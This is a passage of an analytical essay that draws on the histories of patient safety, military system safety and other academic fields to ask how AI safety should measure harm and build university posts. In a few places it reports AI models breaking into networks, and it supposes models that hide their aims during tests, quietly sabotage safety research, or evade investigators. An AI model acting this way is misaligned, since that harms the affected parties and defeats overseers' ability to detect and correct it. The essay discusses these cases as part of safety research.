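Research contributed a great deal to the fall in these infections. Without earlier studies of how bacteria reach the blood, the five practices on the checklist could easily have been useless. They came from a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention list of the practices most likely to work, according to MDedge, and a university team turned them into a programme. AHRQ PSNet's *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2011) notes that AHRQ funded the programme.

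Hospitals could use this knowledge without copying Michigan. In England, years of government pressure, much of it unpopular, seem to have reduced infections as quickly as in Michigan. Researchers identified what worked, but managers and regulators had more than one way to get staff to do it.

Other remedies have done better in studies than in ordinary hospitals. Surgeons who tested a safety checklist in several countries cut deaths by 47%, but Bates and Singh report mixed results where hospitals adopted it later. Early studies found that software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions reduced injuries from drugs, but more recent data suggest that it may have no effect as hospitals now use it. Wears and Sutcliffe would blame the absence of psychologists and engineers, and Bates and Singh likewise point to neglect of training and of how staff work.

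Assigning credit for AHRQ's 13% is even harder, because hospitals were adopting research findings, responding to payment penalties and installing electronic records during the same years. *Insights into temporal patterns of hospital patient safety* makes the general point that it is hard to separate the effects of particular measures using long-term trends, partly because few hospitals record exactly when they changed their practice.

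### Aircraft, missiles and submarines

In the decade before 1977, the accident rate for naval aircraft was roughly flat, perhaps rising slightly towards the end. Banas called this a "stalemate" between better technology and the growing complexity of aircraft, which took more people to operate and maintain. The flat rate is weak evidence that MIL-STD-882 failed, because the standard had hardly had a chance to affect the Navy's aircraft. The Navy signed its first contract with a system safety requirement in 1969, and most of its aircraft during that decade came from older designs.

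Banas also reports that the Navy lost about $400 million worth of aircraft a year to accidents between 1972 and 1975, and that material failures or poor design accounted for about a third of that. Even if hazard analysis of the equipment had found every flaw, it could not have prevented much more than a third of the losses. The rest had other causes, such as pilot error, which better design can reduce but not eliminate.

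The Air Force's record covers a longer period. Its rate of major accidents fell from about 44 per 100,000 flying hours in 1947 to about 3 in 1970, and to roughly 1.5 by the late 1980s. The average fall was about 11% a year before 1970 and 3% to 4% a year afterwards. Most of the improvement came from better engines, training and maintenance, before the standard could have had much effect. The remaining accidents may have been harder to prevent, so the slower fall after 1970 doesn't prove that system safety was useless. The services have also changed how much damage makes an accident "major", which complicates long-term comparisons.

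Missile accidents are even harder to interpret. A fire at a Titan II silo in Arkansas killed 53 workers in 1965, and an explosion at another Arkansas silo killed an airman in 1980 after a dropped socket punctured a fuel tank. Minuteman, the first missile with a contractual safety programme, has had no comparable accident. But Titan II used liquid propellants that ignite on contact with each other, and Minuteman uses solid fuel, which is much easier to store. The choice of fuel could explain most of the difference.

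The strongest military example is SUBSAFE, a separate programme that the US Navy created after losing the submarine *Thresher* and all 129 people aboard in 1963. The *Thresher* was the 16th submarine the Navy had lost to causes other than combat since 1915. SUBSAFE requires documented proof that the parts and workmanship that keep water out meet its standards. The Navy has lost one submarine since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Submarines improved in other ways too, but luck is unlikely to explain more than 60 years without losing a certified boat. Like the central-line programme, SUBSAFE targeted a specific danger and checked that people followed the rules.

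The services adopted system safety at different times, so researchers could isolate the effect of MIL-STD-882 by comparing similar aircraft with and without a contractual safety programme. They would compare the aircraft after the same number of flying hours, since new models tend to crash more often in their first years. If the standard worked, accidents caused by design flaws should fall more in the aircraft with a programme. Accidents unrelated to design should change about equally in both groups, and if they did not, something other than hazard analysis probably affected the accident rates. The services keep detailed accident records, so much of the data may still exist.

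### What AI safety can count

AI safety has better figures on its own growth than on harm. A funder can use counts of conference papers and research fellows to see whether the field is attracting researchers, but these counts don't measure whether AI systems do less damage. In patient safety, the number of papers multiplied in the same years that harm in North Carolina's hospitals barely changed.

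The most useful measure of harm covers driverless cars. American regulators have required companies to report crashes since 2021, and some operators publish the distance their cars travel, so researchers can compare injuries per million miles with those of human drivers. Nobody publishes a comparable rate across companies for chatbots and AI agents. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news reports that people submit. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than in 2023, but AI use and press interest also grew.

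Large developers must now report serious incidents to California and the European Union. These reports will add more reliable cases, but only of incidents that a company notices. Hospitals missed half of their harm events even with nurses at the bedside, and Claude's break-ins showed that AI companies can miss serious incidents too. If the number of reports rises over the next few years, better detection will be at least as likely an explanation as more dangerous models.

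Counting events is least useful for the catastrophes that worry many AI safety researchers most, because none has happened. If an event has not occurred in *n* years, researchers can use a standard rule of thumb to rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n* a year. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore still be compatible with one every three or four years. The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is implausible when the models keep changing. Researchers have to judge work on preventing these catastrophes by whether its arguments and experiments are sound.

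For more common problems, AI companies could run better trials than hospitals can. A company could choose one harmful behaviour, such as an agent deleting files without permission, and count how often it happens per million tasks. It could then give a new safeguard to a random half of its customers and compare the two groups within weeks. In Michigan, the organisers asked infection-control staff from outside the intensive care units to report the rates, and an outside evaluator such as METR could report them for AI. Whenever the company changed its definition of the behaviour, it would need to count under both the old and new definitions for a while, or it would lose the trend, as AHRQ did in 2020.

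## Whether AI safety should build through universities

To learn whether AI systems are becoming safer, researchers have to repeat the same measurements for years, and someone has to employ them while they do it. Universities can offer jobs that last for decades. The argument for making AI safety a university discipline, with its own professors and degrees, has four premises:

1. Lasting posts let people work on problems that take many years.
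2. Findings are more credible if the researcher is independent of the developer.
3. Peer review makes findings more accurate.
4. System safety and patient safety needed university posts to develop.

Critics object that doctorates take years while models change in months, that universities reward work on problems that quickly lead to papers, and that companies have the newest models and most of the computing power. Supporters also have to show that universities would do better than the alternatives, since a non-profit can also be independent of developers and a government institute can offer long-term jobs.

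System safety and patient safety grew only partly through universities. System safety spread through the aerospace industry with very few professors, and most patient safety researchers already had clinical jobs. University posts seem to have mattered more for criticising the fields' methods than for applying them.

### Long problems and short papers

Leveson could keep developing her alternative to fault trees for more than 20 years because she was a professor. OpenAI's team for aligning systems smarter than humans was working on a problem that would take just as long to solve, but the team lasted ten months. A company can move its staff to more urgent work at any time, and a non-profit may have to when a grant ends.

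But Leveson already had a permanent post. A new American professor usually has about six years to earn one, mostly by publishing, so spending four of them on a problem that may yield nothing is a big risk. Running an automated test on the newest models is much less risky, and nearly all safety papers at the main AI conferences already rely on automated scores. So the critics are right about the incentives of young academics, who do much of the research. A funder could weaken those incentives by paying for eight-year posts and asking the university to judge the people who hold them on their two or three best pieces of work.

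Universities also have to persuade people that the posts will last, and USC's treatment of its tenured safety professors makes that harder. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, found that barely half of the young American scientists they surveyed expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The survey covers science in general, and people's intentions change more easily than their careers, but a new discipline would need to recruit young scientists like these.

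Philosophy is doing better. In October 2026, *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) described "exploding demand" for philosophers who specialise in AI, although the job market for other humanities scholars may be worse than ever. A philosopher who asks which values an AI system should follow doesn't need a company's computers, so a university can provide almost everything the job requires.

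### Professors who join companies

Researchers who train and test models have much more to gain by leaving academia. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a study of American AI researchers, found that the top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. Researchers who move permanently to industry publish 65% fewer papers a year on average, according to a summary of the study, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. Their earnings rise by 63% relative to similar people who change jobs within academia.

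Publishing at a leading AI conference makes researchers more likely to leave academia for industry. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared people whose papers had been accepted at such a conference with similar people whose papers had been rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. They estimate that such moves keep about 1,000 AI papers a year out of the public domain, which is about three-quarters of the number of safety papers Silva counted at ten conferences in 2025.

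This is awkward for anyone who wants to build a discipline on peer-reviewed papers, because the papers that might win someone a professorship also attract offers from companies. But neither study covers safety researchers separately, and the shift that Miserocchi and colleagues document happened between 2005 and 2020, mostly before the current boom.

More recent figures suggest that the movement has continued. In 2011, new AI PhD graduates went to industry and academia in almost equal numbers. By 2022, 70.7% went to industry and 20% to academia, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The article also reports that about 70% of the academics in Akcigit's study who moved to companies were still there five years later.

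Some of the academics who left universities in 2026 had worked on safety. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who had both studied how to test whether language models are trustworthy, joined Meta in July, according to *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张). *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that in the same month Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the most prestigious award in mathematics and, minutes later, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. He may well achieve more there than at a university, but outsiders will be able to check only what the company publishes.

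### Access without a company job

Companies attract academics with computing power and data as well as money. The dean of Stanford's business school, who had two professors away for the year, told a reporter she worried about losing faculty to companies with more of both (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026). Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed the data, computing power and budget that safety research on the newest models requires. Academic laboratories built about 65% of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s but less than 10% in the 2020s, according to 爱范儿.

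Universities can still do a good deal of AI safety research with fewer resources than AI companies have. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes eight tasks designed to resemble research at the leading AI companies, and each allows only 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia chip that many universities own or can rent. Academics can also download open models and examine their internal calculations, which is all that some interpretability research needs. But they can't use an open model to find out why a company's unreleased model broke into a real network. Anthropic tried to answer that question by rerunning its own models.

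Joint posts are one way to get access. A professor could spend two days a week at a company and keep a university salary and students, or take a year's leave and come back with new knowledge. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks this is how it ought to work, but expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry because the resources are hard to give up. Second jobs provide a growing share of AI academics' income. A professor who earns half their income from a developer is not independent of it, even if the university's name makes their findings look more credible. At the least, the contract should protect the right to publish without the company's approval.

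Outside evaluators can sometimes get access without either kind of job. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR look closely at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. As in one of METR's earlier reviews, Anthropic could remove private information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

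A university would not have solved this problem. A professor who wanted the same access would probably have had to accept the same terms, and would then have struggled to publish because reviewers couldn't see the paper's best evidence. A journal could instead send one or two reviewers to the company to read the evidence under a confidentiality agreement, and publish their opinion of whether it supports the conclusions.

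Reviewers of AI safety research also disagree a great deal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. When the researchers worked separately, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is little better than guessing. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs, counting only the judgments they felt strongly about. Sometimes one of them had misread a proposal. Judging a proposal is harder than finding mistakes in a finished paper, but the result suggests that journals should have reviewers talk to each other before deciding. The reviewers could work anywhere if their employers gave them the time.

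Government institutes are independent of developers and offer steady jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the leading language models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers those released from 2022 to October 2025. The institute's tests of hacking ability and other security risks are better suited to a government than to a doctoral student. But its staff mostly study what the government wants to know.

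European law gives approved researchers the right to request data from the largest online platforms to study serious risks to society. A similar right for AI models would let academics choose their own questions without relying on a company's goodwill. The AI Act goes part of the way by letting the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but they would work for the Commission.

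### Whether there is time for doctorates

System safety and patient safety took very different lengths of time to acquire academic institutions. The Air Force first required system safety work in 1962. A year later, USC began a master's degree for military staff in Europe, using an institute that already existed, but system safety was only ever one course within its safety degrees. No established research journal had "system safety" in its title until 1988, 26 years after the requirement. Patient safety had a journal only three years after *To Err Is Human*, because an existing journal about the quality of care added "safety" to its name in 2002. Specialist master's degrees in patient safety followed a few years later.

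AI safety would have a mature journal in about 2051 on the slower schedule and in 2028 on the faster one, counting from August 2025, when the European Union's duties for providers of general-purpose models began. Patient safety moved quickly by borrowing, which AI safety can do too. The number of experienced supervisors is harder to increase. A doctoral student who starts in Britain in autumn 2027 will finish in about 2031 and may need several more years before supervising anyone.

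By then AI may do much of the research. In TasteVal, 20 models and 24 human experts each tried to get the best result on a research task. They designed the experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported back. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, meaning it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but perhaps only slightly. It also cost about one-thirtieth as much.

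The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would increase by a factor of 2^16, or about 65,000, over a four-year doctorate. That estimate extrapolates from less than a year of data, so it is too unreliable to plan around. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, and found that it had doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration. Even at that rate, quality would improve about tenfold during the doctorate.

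The tasks had quick results that were easy to check, and someone had already chosen the problems. Models do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. Baig and colleagues found that when Claude Fable 5 chose between two safety proposals, it agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another researcher. The test used only 92 pairs, so the model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and most other models' scores were hard to distinguish from guessing.

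Models also struggle to complete a whole project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The test covered only one method, so others might be easier or harder to invent.

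Reports from inside the companies are mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. That figure comes from a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), which gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

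Training people mainly to run experiments therefore looks like a poor investment. Teaching them to choose problems and recognise bad results looks better, and a good doctorate does both, although models may match people at these skills by 2031. Doctoral students also start publishing well before they graduate, so the field wouldn't have to wait four years to benefit.

The value of a new doctoral programme depends on how soon AI can do safety research without people. If that happens before 2030, the programme will have produced some papers but few independent researchers. If it takes until 2045, the field will need professors, and the programme's students could have become professors by then. Nobody knows which is more likely, so it makes sense to spend some money on doctorates, but not to cut back quicker kinds of training to pay for them.

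### How much two histories can prove

System safety and patient safety both survived, so they can't show how often similar efforts fail. They also had different funders, involved different professions and grew in different decades. With only two cases, a historian could give most of the credit to mandates, money or journals, and little in the record would rule out any of these explanations. Both histories are also largely American. Even the short British history of patient safety differs, with more government control and less campaigning by doctors.

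The older fields' accidents were easier to see than many of the harms that AI safety researchers fear. Everyone could see a wrecked missile silo, but a model that hid its real aims during tests, or quietly did bad work when asked to help with safety research, might leave no obvious damage until it was too late to learn from it. The older fields could improve their rules after each accident, but AI safety might not get that chance after the worst one.

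The difference is smaller for patient safety than for missiles, because the Harvard researchers had to search old case records to find the injuries. AI companies have records of what their models did, and Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching those records. So the experience of patient safety may apply to AI harms that leave traces in the records. It is much less useful when a model can tell which evidence investigators will look at.

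### Muehlhauser's other fields

System safety and patient safety are only two cases, so a wider sample helps. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at how several other young fields and movements had grown. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, which wanted lessons for its grants on AI risk. He mainly found that funders who want a new academic field can often create one by the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres.

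His method doesn't show which of these mattered most, because funders usually paid for several at once. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields much more quickly, spending under ten hours on the conservative legal movement. He also chose cases partly because they resembled AI safety and had good histories, and people rarely write good histories of fields that failed.

Muehlhauser did include two fields that grew very slowly: cryonics, which preserves people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom. Supporters of both sought publicity before they had done much science, and they were dismissive of scientists in the closest fields, who then worked to keep them out. Muehlhauser is unsure how much this mattered, since the ideas may not be feasible. AI safety is better placed because its papers already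 appear at the main machine-learning conferences, but it could lose some contact with machine-learning researchers if it became a separate discipline that hired and published only among its own members.

Geriatrics, the care of older people, shows what a funder can do by supporting one field for decades. The John A. Hartford Foundation began to concentrate on geriatrics in the early 1980s and had made 560 grants, worth $451 million, by 2012. Besides paying for research and training, it worked with grantees to add questions about older patients to medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject.

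Law and economics, which uses economics to analyse legal rules, took a quicker route into universities. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Henry Manne, its most energetic organiser, later ran seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors. He also helped start a fellowship for economists who wanted a law degree, and 16 of its 33 fellows found academic jobs. Once leading law schools had programmes in the subject, others felt they had to keep up.

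AI safety could copy the seminars immediately. A professor of computer security or statistics who already has a permanent post could take such a course next summer and begin supervising safety students that autumn, without needing a new department. This would largely answer the objection that doctorates take too long.

The best case for acting early comes from bioethics. In the 1960s heart transplants and research scandals raised moral questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. Philosophers, theologians and others began to study them full time, at first largely in two centres, the independent Hastings Center and Georgetown University's Kennedy Institute, founded in 1971. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent only $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s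 through the 1970s.

When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists had already studied the questions and written the textbook, and they had a lasting influence on the law. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did. Bioethicists had much less influence in Britain and the Netherlands, where medical organisations kept their authority over ethics. The same new treatments led to different institutions, which is a good reason not to expect an American plan to work everywhere.

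Governments are starting to ask similar questions about AI, and most of the people who know the newest models work for the companies that build them. Without independent experts who have already studied the subject, a commission or court will have to rely on the companies' staff. Bioethics had both a university institute and an independent one ready in time, and nothing in its history suggests that either would have been enough alone.
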